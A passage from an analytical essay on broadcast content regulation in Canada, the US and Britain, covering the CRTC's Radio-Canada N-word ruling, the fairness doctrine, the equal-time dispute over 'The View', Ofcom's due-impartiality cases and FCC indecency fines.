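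A Black social worker and artist complained that the programme had given no warning, had not explained the word's history and had not invited anyone it has historically been used to insult. The head of the programme replied that the speakers had only quoted a title. The ombudsman also found no breach, so the complainant went to the CRTC.

In June 2022, almost two years after the broadcast, a majority of the commissioners upheld his complaint. They accepted that nobody had used the word in a discriminatory way. But they thought broadcasters had to be more careful since the protests over George Floyd's death, and that Radio-Canada should have warned listeners and avoided repeating the word. Because anyone in Canada could listen online, they judged the segment by "the existing standards in the Canadian community as a whole". They ordered Radio-Canada to apologise in writing, report on how it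 would handle such language in future, and explain what it would do about the recording on its website.

The majority relied on general aims in the Broadcasting Act, such as the aims that programmes be "of high standard" and reflect Canada's multiracial nature, and did not apply the abusive-comment rule or the *Equitable Portrayal Code*. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's 2008 statement that only harm, not offence, could justify intervention. The majority said the segment "may have had a harmful effect" on Black listeners, but they cited no evidence and did not specify the effect.

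Two commissioners dissented. One of them, Caroline Simard, thought the complaint failed under both the abusive-comment rule and the code, which excuses serious discussion. She objected that the majority had assumed, without evidence or a public consultation, that French-speakers should treat the French word as English-speakers treat the N-word. She considered the relevant listeners to be those in Greater Montreal, the area the station's licence covered. She also doubted that the segment could have gone ahead under the majority's advice, since listeners had to know which book it was about. The speakers had already used about a dozen substitutes for the title.

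Joanne Levy, a former journalist, didn't think attitudes had changed as much as the majority supposed. She said the English word was already unacceptable in casual speech in the late 1960s, when she came across Vallières's book in a university course. She quoted the CRTC's earlier policy of ruling in favour of free expression except in cases of "the most flagrant excess". Both dissenters pointed out that in June 2021 the Council had cleared a private Montreal station, 98.5 FM, after people said the French word on air while discussing another professor's suspension.

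Some 50 Radio-Canada personalities, fearing censorship and self-censorship, signed an open letter against the decision, according to Global News' *Radio-Canada personalities urge broadcaster to fight CRTC N-word decision*. In Town and Country Today's *Radio-Canada to appeal CRTC N-word decision and apologize to complainant*, the complainant said he thought the backlash came from people resisting necessary change. Radio-Canada appealed the decision, but it also apologised to him in July 2022 and wrote new guidelines that autumn.

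### What the court decided

The Attorney General of Canada was the opposing party in Radio-Canada's appeal, but in December 2022 he sided with Radio-Canada. The court refused to let the CRTC defend its own decision and appointed a law professor, Paul Daly, to defend it instead. He argued that the commission had to be able to apply the Act's aims directly, because society can change faster than a regulator can rewrite its rules.

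Three Federal Court of Appeal judges unanimously rejected this argument in *Société Radio-Canada v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2023). They held that the aims in the Act may guide the CRTC when it writes or interprets rules, but are not rules themselves. Punishing a station merely for falling short of those aims would give the commission "an unfettered discretion over what can and cannot be said on the air". If attitudes had changed, the CRTC could amend its rules for future broadcasts. The judges also found that the CRTC majority had not weighed Radio-Canada's freedom of expression at all, although the dissenting commissioners had discussed it at length.

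The court set the decision aside and sent the complaint back to the CRTC to decide under the abusive-comment rule and the code. It did not rule on whether the broadcast had broken either. Any regulator whose law contains broad aims such as fairness or respect should take the judgment seriously, because almost everyone supports such aims in general but people disagree when someone has to apply them to a particular sentence.

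By then the complainant had asked the court to remove his name from the case, because he did not want to risk legal costs and had suffered for being associated with the decision. The Council's practice of withholding complainants' names looks sensible by comparison.

### Whose reaction counts

In both cases, people disagreed about whose reaction should decide whether the context excused the words the station had broadcast. Nobody disputed what the words were, and hardly anyone defended using them as insults.

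A regulator could ask how the average person would react, so that a few listeners can't veto what everyone else is happy to hear. Judging by the letters, this test would probably have cleared "Money for Nothing". In the Radio-Canada case, the result depends on whose reactions are averaged. The majority chose all of Canada and Simard chose Greater Montreal, but none of them had a survey of either population. An average also barely reflects the views of a small group, so asking only what most people think is a poor way to apply a rule that protects minorities.

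The obvious alternative is to ask the people the word insults. The gay listener who had been beaten knew something about the word that most Dire Straits fans did not. Nobody checked whether other gay listeners felt the same as he did. If they did, the Atlantic panel was right and the station should have played the edited version.

Members of a group also disagree with each other. Simard listed well-known Black Quebecers, including the novelist Dany Laferrière and the president of the Black Coalition of Quebec, who had criticised the University of Ottawa for suspending a professor over the word or had wanted a more nuanced approach. In October 2020 four Black guests on a Radio-Canada television programme, one of them the complainant, explained that merely saying the word does harm. Radio-Canada loses if one objection is enough, but a regulator that goes by the majority has to know how opinion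 in the group divides. Simard, who had just criticised her colleagues for having no evidence, was confident that saying the title respected the opinion of "the majority of the target audience", but her own evidence was a list of prominent people.

One of the four guests, the hip-hop artist Webster, thought people should nevertheless be able to name the book. He wanted to keep the title as it was, because the weight of the word helps readers see Vallières's error. A regulator that asks only whether a word hurts will miss that someone can find it painful and still think a broadcaster should be free to say it.

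It therefore seems better to ask how a reasonable member of the group would judge the broadcast. This person shares the group's experience of the word, but has also heard the whole programme and knows why the speaker used it. Levy proposed a similar test, based on a reasonable person "aware of the context and circumstances", but did not require that person to belong to the group. Canada's Supreme Court came closer in *Law v. Canada* (1999), which assessed discrimination from the viewpoint of a reasonable person in circumstances like the claimant's.

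A reasonable Black listener in Montreal would probably accept that a discussion about whether a professor may say a title has to include the title, but might fairly expect a warning and fewer repetitions, especially on live radio, where the word comes without notice. So the majority's advice to Radio-Canada was mostly reasonable, but it didn't follow that the broadcast broke a rule. A student who asks a chatbot for the name of Vallières's book, by contrast, has at least chosen to see it.

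The song is a harder case. A reasonable gay listener would see that the song mocks its narrator, but might still ask why a station that cuts swearing from other songs can't play the version without this word. The test therefore has to include how easily the broadcaster could have avoided the insult. Radio-Canada could not have replaced the title without confusing its listeners, whereas CHOZ-FM could have played another recording by the same band. On that view, the Council's second ruling was defensible but rather generous to the station.

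This test is weak because the regulator has to imagine the reasonable person and may give that person its own opinions. In 2008 the Supreme Court moved away from its human dignity test, which included its version of the reasonable person, because the test had proved confusing and had become an extra burden on people who claimed discrimination. A regulator could reduce the risk of substituting its own opinions by consulting real people. It might play the whole song to several groups of gay listeners of different ages, then ask them separately whether the word hurts and whether a station should be free to broadcast it.

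Even this wouldn't settle whether a station had broken the abusive-comment rule, which depends on whether a broadcast would make other listeners more likely to hate or despise gay or Black people. Neither the song nor the book discussion seems likely to have done so. The better argument against them is that hearing such words repeatedly lowers a group's standing over time, which the code calls the "cumulative societal effect of negative portrayal". A panel can't detect a cumulative effect by listening to one recording, so it would need research on what years of such broadcasts do.

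### Radio complaints on hold

In August 2023, less than three months after the court's judgment, the CRTC stopped examining most new complaints about radio. It was receiving hundreds of radio applications and complaints a year and wanted to concentrate on rewriting its rules under a new broadcasting law. The CRTC (2023) expected the deferral to last about two years and cause no "undue prejudice in general". Anyone who wanted an earlier decision had to provide evidence of exceptional circumstances.

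The deferral lasted longer than that. In January 2026 the CRTC (2026) said it would start processing applications it had put on hold, but would end the deferral only when it published a new audio policy. That September, *What's the CRTC even doing?* (Cridland, 2026) quoted radio executives complaining that nothing had happened in the year since the hearings on that policy.

The Council can still rule on private radio during the deferral, but a listener who loses there normally can't take the complaint further. Radio-Canada's listeners normally can't take a complaint beyond the ombudsman, who had sided with the programme in the book-title case. The CRTC has in effect treated disputes about harm to minorities as routine work that can wait, but a ruling three years late is of little use to a listener or to a producer who needs to know the rule.

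Complaints may also matter less in the long run. The CRTC used to consult its complaint files when a station applied to renew its licence, but in August 2026 it renewed a batch of radio licences for indefinite terms (CRTC, 2026). According to Cartt, a Canadian trade publication, the CRTC plans to check on stations through audits, some random and some in response to complaints. An audit can establish how many Canadian songs a station played last month, but it seems unlikely to resolve an argument about a book title.

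## Judging political balance

Suppose a radio station gives a minister half an hour to defend a new tax. A regulator that requires balanced coverage has to decide whether the tax is controversial enough for the rule to apply. If it is, the regulator has to decide whether the tax's opponents should appear in the same programme or could appear in one next week, how much time they deserve, and who may complain if they never appear.

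Balance within each programme protects people who hear only that programme, but it makes polemics and long interviews with one politician difficult. Balance across a service allows both, though only regular listeners will hear every side. Equal time is easy to measure, but it gives a party with 1 per cent of the vote as much airtime as a party with 40 per cent. Proportionate time avoids that problem, but someone has to choose the proportion. In Britain's 2024 general election, Reform UK won 14 per cent of the vote and five seats, while the Liberal Democrats won 12 per cent and 72 seats. A regulator would therefore give Reform slightly more airtime than the Liberal Democrats if it went by votes, and far less if it went by seats.

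A rule that covers only election candidates misses most political argument, but a rule that covered everything people dispute would oblige a geography programme to find someone who thinks the Earth is flat. The three countries have combined these choices differently:

| | Where balance must appear | Share for each side | What the rule covers | Who may complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness doctrine (US, 1949–87) | Across a station's programmes | A reasonable opportunity | Controversial issues of public importance | Anyone |
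| Equal time (US) | Across a station's programmes | Comparable time and placement | Appearances by election candidates | Rival candidates |
| Due impartiality (UK) | In one programme or a series | Whatever suits the subject and programme | News, political and industrial controversy, current public policy | Anyone |
| Balance policy (Canada) | Across a service | A reasonable opportunity | Matters of public concern | Anyone |

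### The fairness doctrine

The FCC set out the fairness doctrine in a 1949 report on whether stations could broadcast editorials. The doctrine required stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to give their audience a reasonable opportunity to hear contrasting views on those issues. The station chose the issues, the speakers and the format, and it could put the other side in a different programme. From 1963, if nobody would sponsor the reply, the station had to carry it free.

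The most famous dispute concerned a related rule on personal attacks. In November 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a fifteen-minute talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. He attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Hargis said a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC sided with Cook, and in 1969 the Supreme Court upheld both the personal attack rule and the wider doctrine in *Red Lion*. The justices held that the rights of viewers and listeners mattered more than those of broadcasters.

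Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, later found that Cook had worked with the Democratic National Committee, which was encouraging demands for reply time as a way to wear down right-wing stations. Cook may still have deserved his reply. But a rule that lets anyone complain gives a political party an inexpensive way to hurt stations it dislikes, especially small ones that can't afford lawyers.

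Broadcasters had warned the Court that they would drop controversial subjects to avoid the cost of replies. The justices thought this was speculation, but said they could reconsider if the doctrine turned out to reduce coverage. In 1985 the FCC concluded that it did. A one-sided programme about abortion could bring a station complaints, legal bills and the loss of airtime it could have sold. The station could avoid all this by playing music all day, at almost no risk, because the FCC hardly ever enforced the duty to cover controversy. It appears to have done so only once, in 1976, against a West Virginia station that had ignored the local argument over strip mining.

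The reasoning is persuasive, but the FCC's evidence was weaker. It consisted largely of incidents reported by broadcasters, who wanted the doctrine abolished. Nobody had counted the programmes that stations aired because of the doctrine.

In 1984 the FCC found that a television station in Syracuse, New York, had broken the fairness doctrine by running advertisements for a nuclear power plant without airing the case against it. Congress voted to write the doctrine into law in 1987, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. That August the FCC abandoned the doctrine in the Syracuse case, and a federal appeals court upheld the repeal in 1989.

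### Talk radio after repeal

If the doctrine had deterred political programmes, stations should have aired more of them after it ended. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested this in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), using the formats that American radio stations reported over two decades. The share of AM stations with a news, talk or public affairs format rose from about 7 per cent in 1987 to about 28 per cent in 1995. It rose much less on FM.

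The timing fits the FCC's theory, but radio also changed in other ways in those years. Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national in 1988, satellites made such programmes cheap to distribute, and AM stations were losing music listeners to FM, which sounded better. The difference between the two bands is hard to explain by repeal alone, because the doctrine ended for both on the same day. A defender of the study could reply that AM stations had the most to gain from a new format, so repeal let them make a change that technology had already made attractive. That is plausible, but repeal applied to every station in the country at once, so the figures can't separate its effect from Limbaugh's.

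The number of talk stations also doesn't show how balanced they were. In 2007 two liberal groups, the Center for American Progress and Free Press, examined 257 news and talk stations owned by the five largest commercial owners. They classified 91 per cent of the weekday political talk as conservative. The groups blamed concentrated ownership more than the repeal, and had no comparable figure from before 1987. Repeal probably gave Americans more political argument on the radio, but many heard only one side of it on their usual station.

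### Equal time for candidates

The equal-time rule survived because Congress had written it into the Communications Act. A station that lets one legally qualified candidate appear must give the candidate's opponents comparable time and placement if they ask within a week. Only an appearance by a candidate triggers the rule, so a host can criticise a candidate every day without the station having to give anyone equal time.

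In 1959 Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago, persuaded the FCC that news footage of the sitting mayor entitled him to airtime too. Within months Congress exempted four kinds of programme from this requirement, provided they were "bona fide", or genuine: newscasts, news interviews, documentaries in which the candidate is incidental, and live coverage of news events.

The FCC judges a news interview programme by three criteria. The programme must be regularly scheduled, the broadcaster or an independent producer must control it, and the producers must choose guests and formats for their newsworthiness, not to help or harm a candidate. The first two are easy to check, but the third requires the regulator to work out what a producer intended.

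For decades the FCC usually accepted producers' claims that their shows qualified for an exemption from the equal-time rule. It exempted the interviews on *Donahue*, a daytime talk show, in 1984, and later those of Jerry Springer and Howard Stern. After the Stern ruling in 2003, an FCC official told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that it was no longer clear which shows the rule still affected (*All things not so equal*). In 2006 FCC staff exempted Jay Leno's interview with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was running for re-election as governor of California, and two radio programmes, one hosted by a sitting governor and the other by a sitting senator. Janow (2012) argued in a law review note that the rule "lacks teeth".

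### The dispute over *The View*

*The View* is a daytime programme on ABC in which a panel of women, most of them critical of President Trump, discuss the news and interview guests. In 2002 the FCC's staff ruled that it qualified as a news interview programme. In January 2026 the FCC (2026) warned television stations not to assume that talk shows were exempt. It said that each past ruling covered one programme as it existed at the time, and that it had seen no evidence that any current talk show would qualify. That was odd, given the 2002 ruling on *The View*. Lawyers at the Broadcast Law Blog thought the notice changed an interpretation that had been common for thirty years.

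The following month James Talarico, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Texas, appeared on the show, and the FCC opened an investigation. According to *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting ‘The View’* (Shepardson, 2026), the agency ordered ABC in March to seek a new ruling, and in April it called in the licences of ABC's stations for early review. ABC filed its petition on 7 May.

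The FCC's case has some merit. Brendan Carr, its Republican chairman, said in NewscastStudio's *Broadcast sector faces renewed scrutiny on political airtime, foreign investment* (2026) that past rulings "were really limited to the four corners of those decisions". Only one of the show's six permanent hosts was there in 2002, and a regulator should be able to check whether a 24-year-old exemption still makes sense. When the FCC (2026) asked for public comment in May, it pointed out that stations may interview any candidate under the rule, which only requires a station that has used the public airwaves to promote one candidate to let the others on.

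Critics of the show mostly rely on counts of its guests. NewsBusters (2026), a conservative watchdog, counted 128 political discussions with guests on the Democratic side and two with guests on the Republican side. ABC replied that its producers choose whom to invite but can't make them accept. The Miami Herald reported that in May ABC listed Vice President JD Vance, Senator Lindsey Graham and Elon Musk among those who had declined, although Vance has since appeared.

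Refusals are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the show had invited equal numbers from each side, Democrats would have had to be 64 times as likely to accept. But the gap doesn't prove that the producers wanted to help candidates. Most of the guests were not running for office, and producers whose audience dislikes Trump have a commercial reason to book guests who also dislike him. The FCC's third factor contrasts newsworthiness with partisan purpose and doesn't cover producers who choose guests to please their viewers. The list of invitations would be better evidence of the producers' intentions than the list of guests, but the FCC would have to inspect a newsroom's private decisions to use it.

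ABC argued in its *Reply Comments in Support of Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026) that counting guests would require the government to keep a running tally of everyone's opinions. It also objected that the FCC had pursued daytime and late-night television while ignoring talk radio, "where candidates routinely appear without their opponents". The objection about radio is the hardest for the FCC to answer, because the statute applies to radio as well. NewscastStudio asked in *FCC’s selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026) why a radio show that has never had a ruling should face less scrutiny than a television show that has. An FCC spokesperson told Noveck (2026), in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*, that ABC should concentrate on its public interest obligations "rather than misleading the public about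 them", a response that did not explain why radio was treated differently.

Even if the FCC wins, equal time won't do what the show's critics want. Talarico got about nine minutes, according to Mediaweek's *The View is being investigated amid crackdown on equal time for politicians*. He was still competing for his party's nomination, and before a primary the FCC treats only candidates for the same nomination as opponents. The Republican senator John Cornyn therefore could not have claimed equal time, although NewsBusters assumed he could. Talarico's main rival, Jasmine Crockett, had already had about 17 minutes on the show, so the person with the best claim was Ahmad Hassan, an obscure Democrat. The rule also covers only broadcasting, so when the late-night host Stephen Colbert put his interview with Talarico on YouTube, as Fortune's *First Colbert, now The View* (2026) reported, no opponent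 could claim equal time.

More than 77,000 people and organisations filed comments, and ABC said most supported the show. ABC had asked its viewers on air to show their support, so the total, like the indecency complaints of 2004, is a poor guide to public opinion. The commenters' arguments are more useful. The Future of Free Speech (2026), writing with other civil liberties groups, stressed that the 2002 ruling had stood for 24 years and that the FCC had told stations they could rely on the exemption without a formal declaration. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, argued that the equal-time law itself is probably unconstitutional because it burdens political interviews in some media and not others.

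ABC seems to have changed its behaviour without waiting for a decision. Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, reported in July that the show had cut its bookings of candidates since February. A political talk show would normally book more candidates as an election approaches. ABC had an interest in showing that the inquiry was doing damage, and the fall may have other causes, but it is what the FCC's own 1985 theory predicts. A broadcaster that fears having to give time to every rival candidate can avoid this by inviting none.

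Bloomberg reported in July that the FCC was close to a decision, according to *The FCC's Assault on ABC and The View Just Got Teeth*, an article on the entertainment site Pajiba. *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026), published on 28 September, still ended its account of the petition with the public comment period. By then the midterm elections were five weeks away, so even a ruling in ABC's favour would have come too late for most of the interviews.

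### What "due" adds

British rules cover all news and much of the political argument in other programmes, not just appearances by candidates. Ofcom's code requires "due impartiality". It defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. What is appropriate depends on the type of programme and channel, what the audience expects, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach.

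In practice, "due" means that the rules are stricter for some programmes and subjects than for others. News bulletins have the least freedom. Outside the news, a presenter may argue for a party's policy every night, provided that the programme or series adequately represents other views and the presenter doesn't use the regular slot to exclude them. On major matters, such as a national dispute over immigration, the code is stricter and requires an appropriately wide range of significant views, with due weight for each, in the programme itself or in clearly linked programmes soon afterwards. These rules still let a British channel have a strong political leaning, which many Americans who miss the fairness doctrine might not expect.

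In February 2024, with an election expected within the year, GB News, a channel with mostly right-wing presenters, gave the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an hour to answer questions from a studio audience. Some of the questions were critical, and Ofcom had no objection to the format. But it found a breach because the audience could not challenge his answers, the presenter rarely did, and the channel had not announced a linked programme that would put other views. The ruling makes "due" clearer than the definition does, since GB News could have complied by having its presenter press Sunak or by scheduling a similar hour with the Labour leader. But like the FCC's factors for indecency, the word still leaves a producer planning a new format to guess what the regulator will expect.

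### Politicians reading the news

Ofcom also has a firmer rule, 5.3, which bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in "any news programmes" except in rare cases. In 2023 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, presented a nightly discussion programme on GB News. In one episode he read out a verdict that had just come in from a civil case against Donald Trump, and in another he introduced reports on killings in Nottingham. Ofcom found that he had acted as a newsreader in both and that GB News had broken Rule 5.3. It found that the channel had also broken Rule 5.1, which requires due impartiality for news "in whatever form".

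GB News challenged both decisions, and in February 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice quashed them in the High Court. Ofcom had accepted that Rees-Mogg's show was a current affairs programme, but argued that the ban applied to the parts of it that were news. The judge held that the rule applied to news programmes, and that a programme could not be both a news programme and a current affairs programme. Ofcom had read the words "in whatever form" into a rule that didn't contain them. She also quashed the finding under Rule 5.1, because Ofcom had treated the breach as a consequence of the politician's role instead of considering whether the news items themselves were duly impartial.

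The judge decided that Ofcom had to apply the rule it had written, not that politicians should present the news. In May 2025 Ofcom proposed a new version that would stop politicians from presenting news in any type of programme. This would prevent channels from avoiding the ban by putting headlines inside a chat show. It would also create borderline cases. A politician who hosts a three-hour phone-in will sometimes have to mention that a minister has just resigned, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as presenting news.

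The FCC and Ofcom both had trouble with programmes that mix news, opinion and entertainment. The American exemption depends on whether a talk show counts as news, and the British ban depended on whether a discussion show did. Rules based on programme type are prone to these disputes, and they give producers a reason to design programmes that fall just outside the stricter category. A rule that applies to each item, as Rule 5.1 does, is harder to avoid but takes more work to enforce.

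### Balance across a service

Canadian law aims to give people a reasonable opportunity to hear differing views. In a 1988 notice on community media, the CRTC explained that someone who watches or listens reasonably consistently should come across a range of views within a reasonable period. The law does not require equal time or balance in every programme.

Judging balance across programmes suits community stations, where volunteers make programmes about causes they care about. A station can give supporters of one side in a foreign war an uninterrupted hour, and meet its duty by giving their opponents an hour on another day. Volunteers can express their own views while the station's managers take responsibility for the overall balance.

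Balance is harder to judge for religious stations, because a station devoted to one faith exists to promote a view. For years the CRTC generally refused to license such stations and preferred a channel shared between faiths. In 1993 it began to license single-faith stations, on condition that they also broadcast differing views, including views about religion. When it licensed Crossroads Television System, a Christian station in Ontario, it required the station to set aside time each week for balance programmes, some of which came from other faiths. But programmes from other faiths don't necessarily offer differing views on a public question. A secular critic might say that an hour of Islamic programming doesn't balance a Christian sermon against abortion, since the imam may agree with the preacher.

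The more general objection is that few people see or hear everything a service puts out. Suppose a station airs twenty political programmes a week, ten from each side, and a listener hears three of them at random. The chance that all three come from the same side is 2 × (10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18), or about 21 per cent. Real listeners choose programmes they expect to agree with, so the true figure is probably much higher. Someone who hears only the breakfast show gets no benefit from balance across the rest of the schedule. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion is in the same position, because they never see its answers to other people.

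### Settled facts

Balanced coverage can mislead when one side is wrong. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although scientists overwhelmingly supported the first. Journalists did this from professional habit, without any regulator requiring it, and a legal duty of balance could easily strengthen the habit.

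A presenter who states the scientific consensus and then hosts a debate between one scientist and one sceptic may still mislead the audience about how divided experts are. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told people exactly how many experts were on each side of several questions. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts were more divided than those who saw only the numbers did, even on questions where nearly all the experts agreed.

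British broadcasters need only give each view "due" weight, so a view with hardly any support among people who have studied the subject is due very little time. A broadcaster may still interview someone who holds it, but should challenge false statements. In August 2017 the former chancellor Nigel Lawson told BBC radio that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous ten years. This was false, and the presenter did not challenge it. Ofcom later found that the BBC had broken the rule on due accuracy in news.

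An earlier case concerned *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary shown by Channel 4 in 2007, which argued that human emissions were not the main cause of warming. Ofcom held that the scientific question was by then essentially settled and so was no longer a matter of political controversy. The impartiality rules therefore did not apply to most of the film, and Channel 4 did not have to include scientists who disagreed with it. Ofcom found a breach of these rules only in the last part, about the effect of climate policy on Africa, because governments were still arguing about that. The finding that the science was settled had the odd effect of giving more freedom to people who denied it, and viewers had to rely on the separate rule against materially misleading them.

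Ofcom's distinction was still sensible. How much carbon dioxide warms the planet is a question of fact, but whether to tax petrol also depends on how people value future generations, poor drivers and economic growth. A broadcaster can treat the warming as known and still have to give both sides of the tax debate a hearing. The risk is that a regulator calls a question settled too soon, as it might have done with official advice on masks in early 2020. It would be safer to require strong agreement among independent experts, not just among governments, and to let broadcasters reopen the question when they have new evidence.

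### Whether a neutral midpoint exists

A deeper objection is that balance assumes a neutral point between two sides, and no such point exists. Suppose one party wants a top tax rate of 30 per cent and another wants 50. A presenter who treats 40 as moderate looks neutral. If the second party then demands 70, the midpoint rises to 50, although nothing about the economy has changed. A party can therefore move the midpoint by becoming more extreme. The midpoint also differs between countries. For example, universal public health care is close to common ground in Britain but divides the parties in the United States. Balancing two sides may also leave out views that no large party holds.

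All this is a good reason not to define balance as a position. But a regulator can judge how a broadcaster treats people without deciding which opinion is correct or central, by asking whether the broadcaster would have done the same if the parties had been reversed. If a presenter interrupts one candidate every twenty seconds and lets the other talk for five minutes, a regulator can see the difference without a theory of the political centre. Testers can check a chatbot's answers for slant in the same way, by swapping the parties in a question and comparing the replies.

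A regulator that tests for bias by imagining the two sides swapped has to keep everything else that matters the same. If one candidate makes ten false statements and the other makes two, a fair presenter will correct the first more often, and a count of corrections will make the presenter look biased. The regulator should instead compare how the presenter responded to similar statements. The test also doesn't help someone whose view never gets on air, because there is no treatment to compare. For that, the regulator has to decide which views are significant enough to include. During elections, Ofcom has broadcasters consider each party's past and current support, which puts new parties and people without a party at a disadvantage.

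The test of swapping the political sides applies to regulators as well. If the FCC would not order a conservative radio host to justify his interviews with Republican candidates, it should not order ABC to justify Talarico's nine minutes on air.

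## Penalising broadcasters and defending decisions in court

When a regulator finds that a broadcaster has broken a rule, it can publish the finding and take no further action, or it can order a correction or an apology, impose a fine, or shorten or revoke the station's licence. Each choice affects what the station and its competitors will risk broadcasting next, and may give the station a reason to challenge it in court.

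### From a published finding to a lost licence

A published finding doesn't immediately cost a station any money, but it serves as a warning to other producers, advertisers can read it, and it stays on the station's record. In the United States, the FCC may consider earlier offences when it sets a later fine.

A regulator can order a broadcaster to tell its audience about a breach, as Ofcom did when it made London Live broadcast a summary of its ruling on the David Icke interview. A summary informs viewers just as well as a forced apology, and it is less intrusive because it does not make the broadcaster say that it was wrong when it may still believe that it was right.

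The effect of a fine depends on the size of the broadcaster. The $15,000 fine that the FCC proposed against a community college for airing a blues documentary would have been a minor expense for a national network. Ofcom can fine many commercial television channels up to £250,000 or 5 per cent of their qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, so larger businesses can face larger fines. Fines can also move speech to other media. In April 2004 the FCC proposed a $495,000 fine against Clear Channel, a large radio company, over Howard Stern's show. Clear Channel dropped him, and he later moved to satellite radio, where the indecency rules don't apply.

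A short-term licence puts a station on probation, while revocation also punishes listeners, who lose the service. The FCC has rarely needed to revoke a licence to worry a broadcaster. For years it held up renewals while indecency complaints were pending, which made it harder for owners to sell their stations or borrow against them, even when the FCC never decided the complaint.

### The narrow holding in *Pacifica*

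WBAI, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation, played a twelve-minute monologue by George Carlin at two in the afternoon on 30 October 1973. One man complained that he had heard it in the car with his son. In 1975 the FCC ruled the monologue indecent but imposed no fine. It put the ruling in the station's file in case more complaints arrived. An appeals court struck the ruling down, partly because the FCC's definition of indecency would also have covered Shakespeare and passages of the Bible.

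The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four in 1978. It held that the FCC could restrict an indecent broadcast that was not obscene, at least at that hour and with that much repetition. It did not decide whether a station could face a penalty for "an occasional expletive". Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes the FCC needed to win, wrote separately that the case concerned "verbal shock treatment" and not the isolated use of a word. They also relied on the FCC's assurance that it would proceed cautiously.

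For about 25 years the FCC mostly kept that promise. Even after it gave up Carlin's list of words in 1987, it still excused single expletives. In 1992, for example, it took no action when one slipped out during a live programme on a South Carolina radio station.

### One word, one fine

The FCC abandoned this policy in March 2004, when it ruled that Bono's single expletive at the Golden Globes was indecent. Ruane explains that it did not fine the stations because the ruling reversed the FCC's own precedent. That was a fair way to change a rule, since every station learned of the new policy before any was fined for breaking it.

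The FCC was less careful with other programmes that had aired before the change. At the Billboard Music Awards on the Fox network, the singer Cher swore once in 2002, and the television personality Nicole Richie went off script and swore three times in 2003. A Fox employee with a delay button bleeped only the first of Richie's expletives. The FCC found both broadcasts indecent in 2006 but imposed no fine. It treated ABC more harshly over a February 2003 episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue* that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In February 2008, six days short of five years after the broadcast, the FCC fined 45 stations $27,500 each.

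The 2004 Super Bowl halftime show had also aired before the Golden Globes ruling, by about six weeks. The FCC fined CBS $550,000 for the glimpse of Janet Jackson's breast. An appeals court in Philadelphia threw out the fine in 2008 and, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, did so again in 2011. The appeals court found that the FCC had previously excused such brief material and had changed that policy without acknowledging it. In June 2012, more than eight years after the broadcast, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the fine void. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with that decision but warned that stations now knew that brevity would not excuse them.

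### How the fines grew

The FCC's indecency fines rose from $440,000 in 2003 to a record $8 million in 2004. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New York, quoted these figures in *Fox Television Stations, Inc. v. FCC* (2010). The FCC had treated the legal maximum as a limit for each programme, but it began applying the maximum to each station that showed the programme, so a single network broadcast could produce dozens of fines.

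In 2006 Congress raised the maximum fine from $32,500 to $325,000 for each violation, with a limit of $3 million for a continuing violation. At that rate, the 45 stations that showed *NYPD Blue* could have owed $14.6 million instead of about $1.24 million. The maximum later rose with inflation to more than half a million dollars. Coats (2026), in *FCC Penalties Won't Change From 2025, Per Trump*, reported that it would stay at its 2025 level in 2026, an unexpected result of the government shutdown in autumn 2025.

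Higher maximum fines deter lawful programmes as well as unlawful ones. Suppose a live concert would earn a station an extra $1,000, and there is a 1% chance that a performer swears and the FCC imposes the maximum fine. If the maximum is $32,500, the expected fine is $325, so the concert is worth showing. If the maximum is $325,000, the expected fine is $3,250, and a sensible manager cancels the concert even though there is a 99% chance it would have broken no rule. A manager who can't tell what the FCC will call indecent will estimate a higher risk and cancel even more programmes.

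### What a regulator must say when it changes its mind

Fox and other networks challenged the Billboard rulings. In 2007 the Second Circuit held that the FCC had reversed nearly thirty years of policy without explaining why. The FCC had argued that a single expletive could be a harmful "first blow" to a child. The judges replied that the FCC's policy did not match this argument, because it let children hear the same word in some other programmes.

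The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in 2009. It ruled that an agency changing a policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The FCC had openly overruled its earlier decisions, and the majority thought it reasonable to treat isolated swearing as harmful, without requiring studies of children. The Court sent the constitutional questions back to the Second Circuit.

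This standard is easy to meet and probably sensible for a regulator whose subject changes quickly, because an agency that had to prove every revision superior would struggle to correct early mistakes. But good reasons for a new rule don't help a station penalised for something it broadcast before the rule existed.

### The Second Circuit's case against the whole policy

In July 2010 the Second Circuit struck down the entire indecency policy as too vague. The judges thought broadcasters could not tell in advance which expletives were essential to a work of art or which programmes counted as genuine news interviews. The FCC had condemned "bullshitter" because it was said in a morning television interview, then cleared it because the interview was genuine news. At the hearing, a judge asked whether a programme warning teenagers about sex before marriage would be allowed, and the FCC's lawyer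 answered, "I suspect it would". The court wrote that this was "simply not good enough" with millions of dollars at stake.

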